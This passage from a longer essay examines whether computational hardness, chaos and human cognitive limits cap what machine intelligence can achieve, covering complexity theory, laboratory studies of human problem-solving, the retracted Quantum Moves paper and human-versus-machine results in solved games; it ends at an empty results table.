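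Shannon proposed that a program should examine only the plausible moves, as good players do. If it looked at six moves in each position instead of 35, a ten-million-fold gain in speed would let it search about nine moves further ahead, as it would with ideal pruning. But the program needs good judgement to do this safely, because one of the 29 discarded moves might win the game. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*, programmers found it difficult to tell a computer which moves to ignore, and programs that examined every move with alpha-beta pruning became very successful from the 1970s.

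A 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, notes that the ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line over more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially. According to the post, designing better machines will probably show similar diminishing returns, though nobody can be sure. However, every 400 rating points multiplies the expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a straight line in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. The line also continued past the level of the best human players.

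### Problems that are hard for everyone

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. In the table, a computer that can just manage a problem of size 100 in the time available is replaced with one 10 million times faster.

| Steps needed | Largest problem before | Largest problem after |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 100 | 1 billion |
| *n*² | 100 | About 316,000 |
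| *n*³ | 100 | About 21,500 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 123 |

A method is *efficient*, in the usual technical sense, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admits that this definition can mislead. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient but would run much faster in practice than an "efficient" one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such cases are rare enough that the definition has proved useful.

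The most important open question in the field goes back to a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel asked how hard it is to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer could try every string, but Aaronson points out that 1,000 binary symbols allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the stars would burn out long before the computer finished. Gödel wondered whether a much faster method might exist. If it did, he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

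Gödel's question is now part of a more general one, whether *P* and *NP* are different. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and *NP* is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but a large one may be very hard to complete. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but nearly all specialists assume they do.

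An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient method for one NP-hard problem would give an efficient method for everything in NP. The venture capital firm Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025) lists everyday examples, such as finding the shortest trip through a set of cities or choosing the most valuable items that fit within a bag's weight limit. Pebblebed argues that any superintelligence would face problems like these everywhere, just as we do.

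Chess and Go are harder still in their general form, which allows boards of any size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that working out who wins from a given position in generalised chess takes exponential time in the worst case. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under one common version of the rules. Neither proof depends on P and NP being different. Both concern how the work grows as the board gets larger, so they do not set a limit on play on an ordinary board. They also concern perfect play, which is not necessary to beat the world champion.

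Games with several players raise another difficulty. Methods for finding an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are efficient relative to the size of the game's payoff table, but that table is enormous for poker. In general games, players may gain or lose together. The mathematician John Nash proved that every such game with finitely many players and choices has at least one *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. His proof does not give a quick way to find one.

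The difficulty is like that of following a trail through a huge building. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and you start in a room with no way in. The trail can't loop, because some room would then need two ways in, so it must end somewhere. But the building may have more rooms than the universe has atoms. *PPAD* is the class of problems that a computer can efficiently turn into a search for the end of such a trail.

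Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in games with four or more players is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Other researchers soon extended the result to three players, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved it for two in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, the proof builds a game in which every equilibrium carries out the steps of a trail-following problem. Anyone who could quickly solve all such games could therefore quickly find the end of any trail.

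Accepting a rough answer does not always help. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), Aviad Rubinstein assumed that the worst trails take exponential time to follow. He proved that even an approximate equilibrium, for some small margin of error, can then take roughly *n* to the power log *n* steps to find, where *n* is the number of options each player has. With 1,000 options and logarithms to base 2, that is around 10³⁰ steps, compared with a million for a method that takes *n*² steps.

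These limits apply to people as well as machines. If the hardest games have no quick solution, traders can't be relied on to find the equilibrium either. Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, says that if P and NP differ, that limits all ordinary digital computers, and plausibly brains too. He adds that machines could outdo people without solving every hard problem efficiently, because they would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

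### Do hard problems keep every advantage small?

Some critics accept that machines can overtake people but think the difficulty of real problems will keep the lead small. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues this about machines that design their successors. He believes digital minds are possible but doubts they will improve suddenly.

Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and imagines a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. That machine could design one about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and the one after it about 9%, because each factor of improvement is the square root of the one before. Together, these gains would at most double the first machine's intelligence, so its successors would approach four times the team's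 level. On Naam's figures, steep difficulty prevents an explosion but still allows machines well above the human level.

Gwern thinks that Naam and others rely on a more general argument, and reconstructs it from these premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
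3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The conclusion is that neither the best machine nor all such machines together would have much effect on the world. Gwern accepts that this follows from the premises but thinks every premise is questionable or false.

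One weakness is that hardness proofs usually concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method can solve every instance of a problem exactly, but the instances people meet often have patterns that make them easier. Gwern cites a program that turned a planning problem about satellites into a logic puzzle with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds, although such puzzles are NP-hard in general. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, later turned out to be easier than it looked. AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learnt from known proteins to predict the shapes of new ones without simulating every atom.

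This reply answers the claim that most practical tasks are hopeless once they get large, but it doesn't work for every task, because some problems seem hard in typical cases too. Cryptographers deliberately look for such problems. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A machine 10 million times faster would still need about a million years. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI, but it also predicts that even a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers.

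A solver can sometimes avoid the hard problem. A spy who cannot break a cipher may steal the key or tamper with the computer before its owner receives it. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines painted on the floor. Gwern is right that such workarounds matter, though people can use many of them too.

It also helps that most people who face a hard problem don't need the exact answer. Logistics companies don't need the shortest possible route, and programs have come within 0.05% of the best possible tour of nearly two million cities. But this also partly supports the opposing view, that there is little room for improvement. If a quick rule of thumb already gets within 1% of the optimum, a far better mind can gain only the last 1%.

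Approximation also has limits. Suppose a logic puzzle has many conditions, each involving three different true-or-false variables and failing for only one of their eight possible combinations. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction on every such puzzle, even when some setting satisfies all the conditions. Efficient methods may still do much better on typical puzzles, as the satellite example shows.

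Complexity classes also leave out *constant factors*, the differences in running time that do not depend on the size of the problem. Two solvers can face the same growth in difficulty, yet one can run a million times faster because it has better hardware and more efficient code. Gwern uses this to reject the claim that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems. The table above shows that whether he is right depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a machine 10 million times faster can handle a problem over 3,000 times larger, but if the work doubles with each unit of size, the same speedup only raises the manageable size from 100 to 123.

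More computers don't change this much. In the exponential case, solving a problem of size 200 would take about 10³⁰ times as much computing as solving one of size 100. For problems whose difficulty grows this way, Naam's side is right that a big increase in resources only slightly increases the size of problem that can be solved. The constant-factor reply then shows only that a machine can get slightly further than a human, so the limit isn't exactly at the human level.

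Even a small advantage can decide a contest. A runner who is a fraction of a second faster wins the race, and a small edge on each move in chess becomes a near-certain win over a match. Some advantages also accumulate. A player who makes a serious mistake on 2% of moves has a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without one, compared with 67% for a player who makes one on 1% of moves. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about 60% more money after 50 years.

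These examples show that small advantages can matter a lot, but some tasks, such as making a booking, have no opponent to beat and no way for a small gain to build into a larger one. The examples also show only the value of being better, not how much better a solver can become.

Gwern's comparison of animals shows how diminishing returns can still have large effects. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat about 760 million and a human about 86 billion. A cat does not seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so extra neurons appear to bring diminishing returns, yet the further increase to the human number allowed one species to reshape the planet. Gwern also imagines two worms, each with 302 neurons, debating whether having more would be useful. The sceptical worm points out that mazes become exponentially harder as they grow, and concludes that larger brains would hardly be worth the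 extra food.

The parable is a fair objection to treating hardness alone as evidence of a ceiling. Any species could have made the same argument, and all but the most capable would have been wrong about whether greater ability was possible. But the parable doesn't show that the next step beyond humans would add as much ability as the step from worms to humans did.

### Why no method is best at everything

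In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a different result, the *no-free-lunch theorem* for optimisation. They proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions, provided that no method checks the same candidate twice. This seems to rule out a general problem-solver.

To see why, suppose each of three closed boxes either contains a prize or is empty. There are eight possible arrangements, and the first box you open contains a prize in four of them, whichever box it is. By the second box you will have found a prize in six, and by the third in seven. The order makes no difference, even if you choose the second box based on what you saw in the first, because when every arrangement is equally likely, the contents of one box give no information about the others.

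Now suppose the left-hand box is always empty. Four arrangements remain, and the middle box contains a prize in two of them. A searcher who starts in the middle succeeds at once half the time, while one who starts on the left always wastes the first attempt. When the world has some structure, a method that fits it is better than one that does not.

The real world has a lot of structure. Nearby places tend to have similar weather, and a small change to a bridge usually makes a small change to its strength. Most mathematically possible scoring functions look like random noise, so nobody has any reason to optimise them. The theorem therefore allows one method to beat another on every problem people face, provided it does worse on problems that never arise.

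The theorem applies to people too. Averaged over all possible scoring functions, the best human expert does no better than someone guessing at random. This also undermines Yampolskiy's idea of ranking minds by their average over all possible problems, because every searcher ties if "all possible" includes every scoring function with equal weight. Anyone making a useful comparison has to specify which problems count and how often they come up.

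### Why chaos limits prediction

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows all their laws. In a *chaotic* system, small differences at the start grow exponentially until they change the outcome completely. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this in 1963, using a simple model of moving air. Measurements are never perfectly accurate, so a forecaster always starts with some error that then grows.

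If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, because the errors take about ten doublings to return to their old size. Measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by about 40 days. As with search depth in chess, each multiplication of the input by the same factor adds the same amount to the range.

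The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the large systems. If so, each halving of the smallest errors extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total range may never exceed a few weeks. Better reasoning cannot remove that limit, because the measurements don't contain the missing information.

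Chaos does not mean that people have already reached the limit of forecasting. A better model or more computing power can still improve a forecast up to its horizon. Beyond that, a good forecaster can give accurate odds, such as how often it rains in April, but cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that human affairs are also unpredictable, since nobody can know exactly who will notice a plan or how they will react. This is a good reason to doubt that any mind could plan years ahead in detail and get everything right the first time.

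It is a weaker reason to doubt that a mind could get what it wants, because controlling an unstable system is often easier than predicting it. Gwern quotes a remark, usually credited to von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. For example, nobody can predict for long which way a broom balanced on a palm will fall, but a person can keep it upright with frequent small corrections. A faster solver can make more corrections if it can observe what is happening and act in time.

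### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch defends a kind of ceiling that is compatible with all this. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a machine could think faster or remember more than a person, but people could in principle explain anything it could.

His model is the universal computer. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one simple machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation that any other such machine can, if it has enough time and memory. But some questions are beyond all of these machines. For example, no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that this limit applies to every physical process, however exotic, and so to every intelligent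 machine. Quantum computers can do some calculations in far fewer steps, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time and memory.

A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can also follow any program, so in this sense people have already reached the highest level of computing. Deutsch thinks that explanation has a similar threshold and that people have crossed it. The step from computing to explaining is uncertain, because a person who can follow any program correctly may still not understand what it does or be able to find the right one for a problem.

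Gwern's main reply is that nobody has unlimited time or paper. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might in some sense understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. Even if it did, the understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant. People have the same problem on a smaller scale. A person doing one calculation a second with a pencil would need about 32 million years to do what an H100 chip can do in one second.

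A defender of Deutsch can answer that people can leave the arithmetic to computers and study the results, as scientists already do. But if an explanation fails Yampolskiy's 120-year test because it is too long to take in within a lifetime, no individual can understand it unless someone can shorten it.

Good explanations are often short. A few laws of motion replace long tables of where the planets have been, and Deutsch is right that this greatly extends what a limited mind can understand. Nobody knows whether everything worth understanding has a short explanation. Even if it does, his claim is about what people could eventually understand, so machines could still do better at any task with a deadline.

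## Laboratory studies of how people search, optimise and play strategically

Psychologists and economists have tested people on many of the kinds of problem described so far, including planning ahead in games, finding short routes and choosing unpredictably. Most of these experiments test one person at a time, without a computer or notes, for an hour or two. They show well how an unaided mind handles a new problem, but because they can't show what a team of engineers could do with software and several years, a poor laboratory result doesn't measure the best that people can achieve.

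### Planning ahead and recognising patterns

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players, but did not look much further ahead. The groups differed more clearly on a memory test. After seeing a position for a few seconds, the strongest players could put nearly every piece back in its place, while the weaker ones could put back far fewer.

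William Chase and Herbert Simon developed this test in *Perception in Chess* (1973), with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three did about equally badly, so the master's general memory was no better than the beginner's. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces as single units, and that recognising a group also brings good moves to mind. The sample was very small, and later experiments found that masters keep a slight advantage even on random boards, but the main result has held up.

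Chess is so complicated that researchers find it hard to work out what a player considered before moving, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to plan to the end of the game.

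The researchers wrote a program that imitates human play. It scores positions by simple features, looks ahead along the most promising lines, and overlooks some features at random, as a distracted person might. They adjusted its settings to match each player. In games between 40 participants, the program correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to adjust it. Thirty other people watched short stretches of play and could tell the program from human players only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

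In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their average Elo rating rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against players at their original level. The estimated depth of their planning grew by about one move over the five sessions. The researchers attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' judgement of positions did not improve. Planning and attention improved in the same way among 1,000 users of a phone app who had played at least 100 games. The app users' judgement, which had started at a lower level, also improved.

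The model estimates that players plan four to six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that people plan the later moves only loosely, and that the estimate falls if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. Estimated depth increases with practice in both versions of the model, so the increase is more reliable than the exact depth.

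When van Opheusden and colleagues gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time looked further ahead but played no better. They also overlooked more features, which seems to have cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. A serious chess player may spend minutes on a move, far longer than the 20 seconds tested here, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from longer thought.

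*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, asks whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two probably work together. In a memory test with 38 participants, better players were especially good at rebuilding the features that matter in the four-in-a-row game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that a player who recognises these features quickly can examine more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. Computers have a clear opportunity to do better here, because six moves is a shallow search for a program, which need not have lapses of attention.

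Outside games, people develop reliable pattern recognition only where they get good feedback. Sotala cites James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, but personnel selectors may never find out how the candidates they rejected would have done. A machine that learnt only from the same records would also lack that information.

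### Short routes and full knapsacks

People do well at some optimisation problems that they can see all at once. In the travelling-salesman puzzle, the delivery van's addresses are shown as dots on a page, and the solver tries to draw the shortest round trip through all of them. MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, gave people puzzles with 10 and 20 dots.

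MacGregor and Ormerod proposed that the difficulty of finding the shortest route through a set of dots depends mainly on how many dots lie inside the outer boundary, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them all. The shortest route always visits the boundary dots in order, so the solver only has to decide where to fit in the others. Their results supported this proposal. People's routes were also much closer to the shortest possible than those produced by three simple computer rules, one of which always goes to the nearest unvisited dot.

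Later figures show people performing less well. On these puzzles, the three rules gave routes that were on average 2.1%, 2.2% and 7.3% longer than the shortest possible. New participants, who were not allowed to undo a line, drew routes that were 2.7% too long with 10 dots and 8.2% too long with 20. These results are impressive for people working by eye, but they suggest that an average person may do no better than a simple rule.

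People are also quick. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, participants solved puzzles with 10 to 120 dots, and their solution times grew in proportion to the number of dots, or nearly so. *Wisdom of the Crowds in TSP* notes that computer methods usually take at least *n* ln *n* steps for *n* dots, which grows slightly faster than *n*. But going from 10 dots to 120 multiplies *n* by 12 and *n* ln *n* by 25, a small difference for a computer that can solve the 10-dot puzzle in a tiny fraction of a second. People have not found a way round the hardness of the problem either, since they draw a good route without proving that it is the shortest.

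Part of the skill seems to come from vision. According to *Wisdom of the Crowds in TSP*, people tend to follow the outer boundary, avoid crossing their own path and join dots that are close together. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) proposes that people first see the dots as clusters, then solve each cluster and join the results. Participants grouped the dots in one task and drew a route through them in another. The route followed the person's own clusters perfectly on 52% of trials, and people may have used other methods on the rest.

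Practice helps up to a point. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let people repeat the same puzzles with feedback, and their routes improved significantly. After too many attempts, however, participants became worse at telling good links from bad ones, and the researchers suggest that participants "ran out of ideas". In *Wisdom of the Crowds in TSP*, researchers built new routes from the links that many people had chosen, and these were better than most of the individual routes. A test of one person can therefore underestimate what even a simple group can do.

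People have much less visual information to use in the *knapsack problem*, which involves choosing the most valuable items that a bag can carry. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms, and the choices are a 6-kilogram item worth £9 and two 5-kilogram items worth £7 each. A simple rule is to keep adding the item with the highest value per kilogram among those that still fit. This rule picks the £9 item, which leaves no room for either of the others, although those two would fit together and are worth £14. If the solver puts one of the £7 items in first, the rule will add the other and reach the best answer.

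In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016), Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts used this idea to measure difficulty. They counted how many items a solver has to choose correctly before the simple rule can complete the best selection. In this example, the number is one. They gave a series of such puzzles to 20 volunteers, and success fell as that number rose. Only a minority found the best selection. Those who did often found it quickly but seemed not to realise that they had, and people kept working long after further effort had stopped improving their results.

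It is understandable that people failed to recognise the best answer, because checking that a set of items fits is easy, but checking that no other set is worth more may mean searching through the alternatives. Murawski and Bossaerts also saw similarities between people's attempts and programmers' methods, although limited memory held people back. The experiment supports the view that mathematical difficulty affects people as well as computers. It does not measure how well a professional, such as a logistics manager, would do with a spreadsheet and several hours to work.

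### Guessing what others will do

In a contest, the best choice often depends on how other people reason. Rosemarie Nagel studied this in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), with groups of 15 to 18 people. Each person chose a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever was closest to a fixed fraction of the average. In one version, the fraction was two-thirds. Someone who thinks the others will choose at random should expect an average of 50 and choose 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that way should choose 22. The next step gives 15, and repeating the reasoning forever leads to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

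In the first round the average choice was about 37, and nobody chose 0. Many choices were near 33 or 22, which suggests one or two steps of reasoning. The choices fell towards 0 when the groups repeated the game.

The experiment measures what people believe about one another as well as how far they can reason, so it doesn't show that people can manage only two steps. With an average guess of 37, the target was about 24, and a player who worked out the full argument and chose 0 would have lost to someone who chose 22. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the same contest for readers of the *Financial Times* in 1997, the average was about 19 and the winning number was 13. Those readers had more time, and many probably knew some economics. A far more intelligent player would gain little in this game from extra steps of reasoning, and would do better to learn how many steps the others take.

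An equilibrium strategy often requires a player to choose at random, which people find difficult. When asked to make up a series of coin tosses, people usually switch between heads and tails too often. In a 1987 experiment, Barry O'Neill had 25 pairs of people play 105 rounds of a card game. In each round, both players chose one of four cards at the same time. The equilibrium strategy was to play the joker 40% of the time and each of the other three cards 20% of the time. If both players followed it, the first player should win 40% of rounds. The first players in the experiment won 41%.

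O'Neill took this as support for the theory. The players had come close to the right proportions overall, but when James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-examined his data in 1990, they found that players' choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. An attentive opponent could therefore have predicted some of their choices.

Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake than laboratory subjects. Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves from ten major tennis matches in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). A player who mixes serves correctly should win equally often when serving to the receiver's left and right, because if one side worked better, the server would gain by serving there more. The winning rates were close to equal, but the players switched sides too often for their serves to be random. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied more than 1,400 football penalties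 and found equal success rates and no excessive switching.

Researchers disagree about whether athletes can use this skill elsewhere. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish footballers played O'Neill's card game much closer to equilibrium than students did. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley then tested American footballers, along with professional poker and bridge players, and found no such advantage. In 2010 Wooders re-examined the Spanish data and found that footballers who had played a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second. This correction brought their totals close to equilibrium, but a truly random player would not have made it.

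The largest study, by Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders (2023), covers nearly half a million serves in more than 3,000 tennis matches. Men's winning rates matched the theory very closely, women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer to it than lower-ranked ones. People can therefore get near an equilibrium strategy in something they have practised for years, an ability that a short session with an unfamiliar card game would not reveal.

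### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, December 2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared many human activities on a single scale and estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Typing is the simplest example. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. Each character of English carries only about one bit on average, because a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

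Another example is a blindfold Rubik's cube contest, in which the solver studies the cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-breaking solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister contrast such rates with the roughly one billion bits per second that they estimate enter the senses.

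Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does. While someone types, the brain also holds the body upright and constantly adjusts many muscles. Few of these adjustments are conscious choices, but they still depend on information. This is a good objection to using the figure for the whole brain, but a weaker one if the figure describes only deliberate tasks that people do one at a time.

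Even then, the rate measures how fast people act and is a poor measure of how well they think. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 35 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second. A beginner who moves at once has a much higher rate but plays much worse. The estimate suggests that machines could easily respond faster than people, but it does not show how much better their decisions could be.

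### Quantum Moves

A well-known claim that people could search better than machines came from *Quantum Moves*, a computer game developed by a team at Aarhus University in Denmark. The player uses a laser beam called an *optical tweezer* to fetch a simulated atom, which appears on screen as a liquid that can slosh or spill, and carry it to a target. The game scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for *fidelity*, which measures how closely the atom's final state matches the target state. The aim is to reach 0.999 in as little time as possible, because delays let outside disturbances spoil the fragile states that quantum computers use.

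In 2016, Jens Jakob Sørensen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that players had succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. ScienceNordic reported that some players found faster solutions than the computer had in more than 100 million attempts. The team also used a computer to improve players' solutions further, and used what they learnt to design a new algorithm, which they claimed beat the leading established methods.

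The physicist Dries Sels soon disputed this in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017), which showed that a simple search could find very good solutions in a few thousand trials, compared with the 740 million in the *Nature* paper. The search works like adjusting a row of 40 knobs, each controlling the tweezer at one moment. It starts with random settings, picks a knob, tries every position while leaving the others alone, and keeps the best. It then repeats this with other knobs until the score stops rising.

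Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist at Aarhus, checked the result in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019). Grønlund ran this search and two other standard methods, and all three beat every player. The simple search reached a fidelity of 0.999 in 0.16 units of game time, while the *Nature* team's best result from starting a computer search with players' solutions was 0.20 units.

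It was still unclear why the original algorithm had done so badly. According to Aarhus University's *How management dealt with the Nature article case*, Grønlund asked for the code in July 2019, and the team handed it over on 1 December after the head of department ordered them to. By 13 December, Grønlund had found a wrong sign in one formula. The error made the algorithm search for the worst laser strength instead of the best, so the program gradually turned off the tweezer meant to carry the atom. The team had run the algorithm 1,961 times for about six hours each, or nearly 12,000 hours in total.

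Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, changed only that sign, and the same program then beat all the players' solutions. He also found that the team had used one algorithm to improve the players' solutions and another on the random starting points, which also made the comparison unfair. The team's paper had credited players with discovering two strategies, but the players had used only one, and the standard algorithms found both.

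*Nature* retracted the paper in July 2020. Aarhus University's Research Practice Committee had already judged the delay in sharing the code to be "questionable research practice". The game's developers accept in ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that they had compared players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". They describe the corrected algorithm as roughly on par with their human-computer results, whereas Grønlund says it beats the players by a massive margin. They probably disagree partly because the developers count solutions that a computer had improved, while Grønlund compares the algorithm with the solutions players found on their own.

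The original claim would have been weak even without the error, because the failure of one algorithm does not show that others will fail. Sels found that the shortest possible time for the task depended almost entirely on non-quantum physics, which may explain why players were so good at it. ScienceAtHome now says that the main problem in the game was not computationally complex.

The Aarhus group tried again with new code and three problems in *Quantum Moves 2*. *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control* (Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues, 2020) describes how players could improve their solutions with an optimiser that ran on their own devices. The results were roughly as good as those of the best standard methods the team tested on a computer cluster. On the original atom-fetching problem, 536 players supplied an average of about 32 starting solutions each. When one standard algorithm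 started from random settings instead, it found only the worse of two strategies, apart from two better solutions out of 20,734.

Starting the search from players' solutions and finishing it on the cluster was the only method that gave roughly optimal results on all three problems. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the liquid on the screen let players draw on their everyday sense of how water sloshes. Their claim is more modest than the one in *Nature*, since the players only had to suggest where to start and a computer did most of the searching.

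## Matches between people and machines in games

Games allow a fairer comparison than *Quantum Moves* did, because both sides follow the same rules, which also determine the winner. Champions are also probably much closer to the human limit than laboratory volunteers are, because people have studied chess and Go for centuries and professionals train from childhood.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has argued that there will still be work for people because computers will always find some mathematical problems difficult or impossible. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the same way, and machines already beat people at both.

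Winning a match shows that a machine is better than its opponent, but not how close either of them is to the best possible play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) therefore distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. Researchers can measure the distance from perfect play exactly only in solved games.

### Solved games

Draughts (checkers in North America) has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. After 18 years of work, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their computers found the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, starting with one piece on the board and adding one at a time. Other programs searched forward from the opening until every line needed for the proof reached one of those positions.

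The forward search took about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions in the game. It could skip most positions because proving that one side can always draw requires only one good reply to each opposing move.

Grandmasters had guessed for decades that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and the best players came close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest player in history, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992 he narrowly won a title match against Chinook, a program that Schaeffer's team had built. He fell ill during the 1994 rematch and withdrew, so nobody knows which was better by then. Chinook defended its title in 1995 with one win and 31 draws, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

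Human knowledge of draughts still contained mistakes. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters had believed for 97 years to be a win for White, until Chinook refuted that belief in less than a second. Such mistakes rarely made a player like Tinsley lose a game. Machines became better at draughts than the best people, but only slightly, because there was hardly any room to improve.

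In 2015, Michael Bowling's team at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Players can't see each other's cards, so the team needed an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. Their program, Cepheus, played against itself. At each decision it recorded how much more it would have won by acting differently, then chose the better actions more often. It went through the whole game 1,579 times, which took 200 computers 68.5 days.

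In poker, the *big blind* is a compulsory opening bet that sets the stakes. An ideal opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. The team imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Those hands, about 61 million in all, would still be too few to tell Cepheus reliably from a perfect player.

Visitors to the team's website then played millions of hands against it. The team took the 821 visitors who played at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that lucky players would not look like strong ones. The top-ranked fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $87 per hundred hands with a $10 big blind. This is a big gap, since professionals often aim to win about 50 thousandths per hand from weaker players. However, the visitors had no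 money at stake, and probably few were professionals.

The poker result also shows why matches can mislead. The leading programs of earlier years had beaten one another by tiny margins, yet an ideal opponent could have won much more from some than from others. A player can keep a serious weakness for years if none of its opponents knows how to exploit it.

### Matches against champions

Chess, Go and most forms of poker are still unsolved, so the evidence for these games comes from matches. The table gives the results from the program's side.

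| Year | Game | Program | Opponent | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
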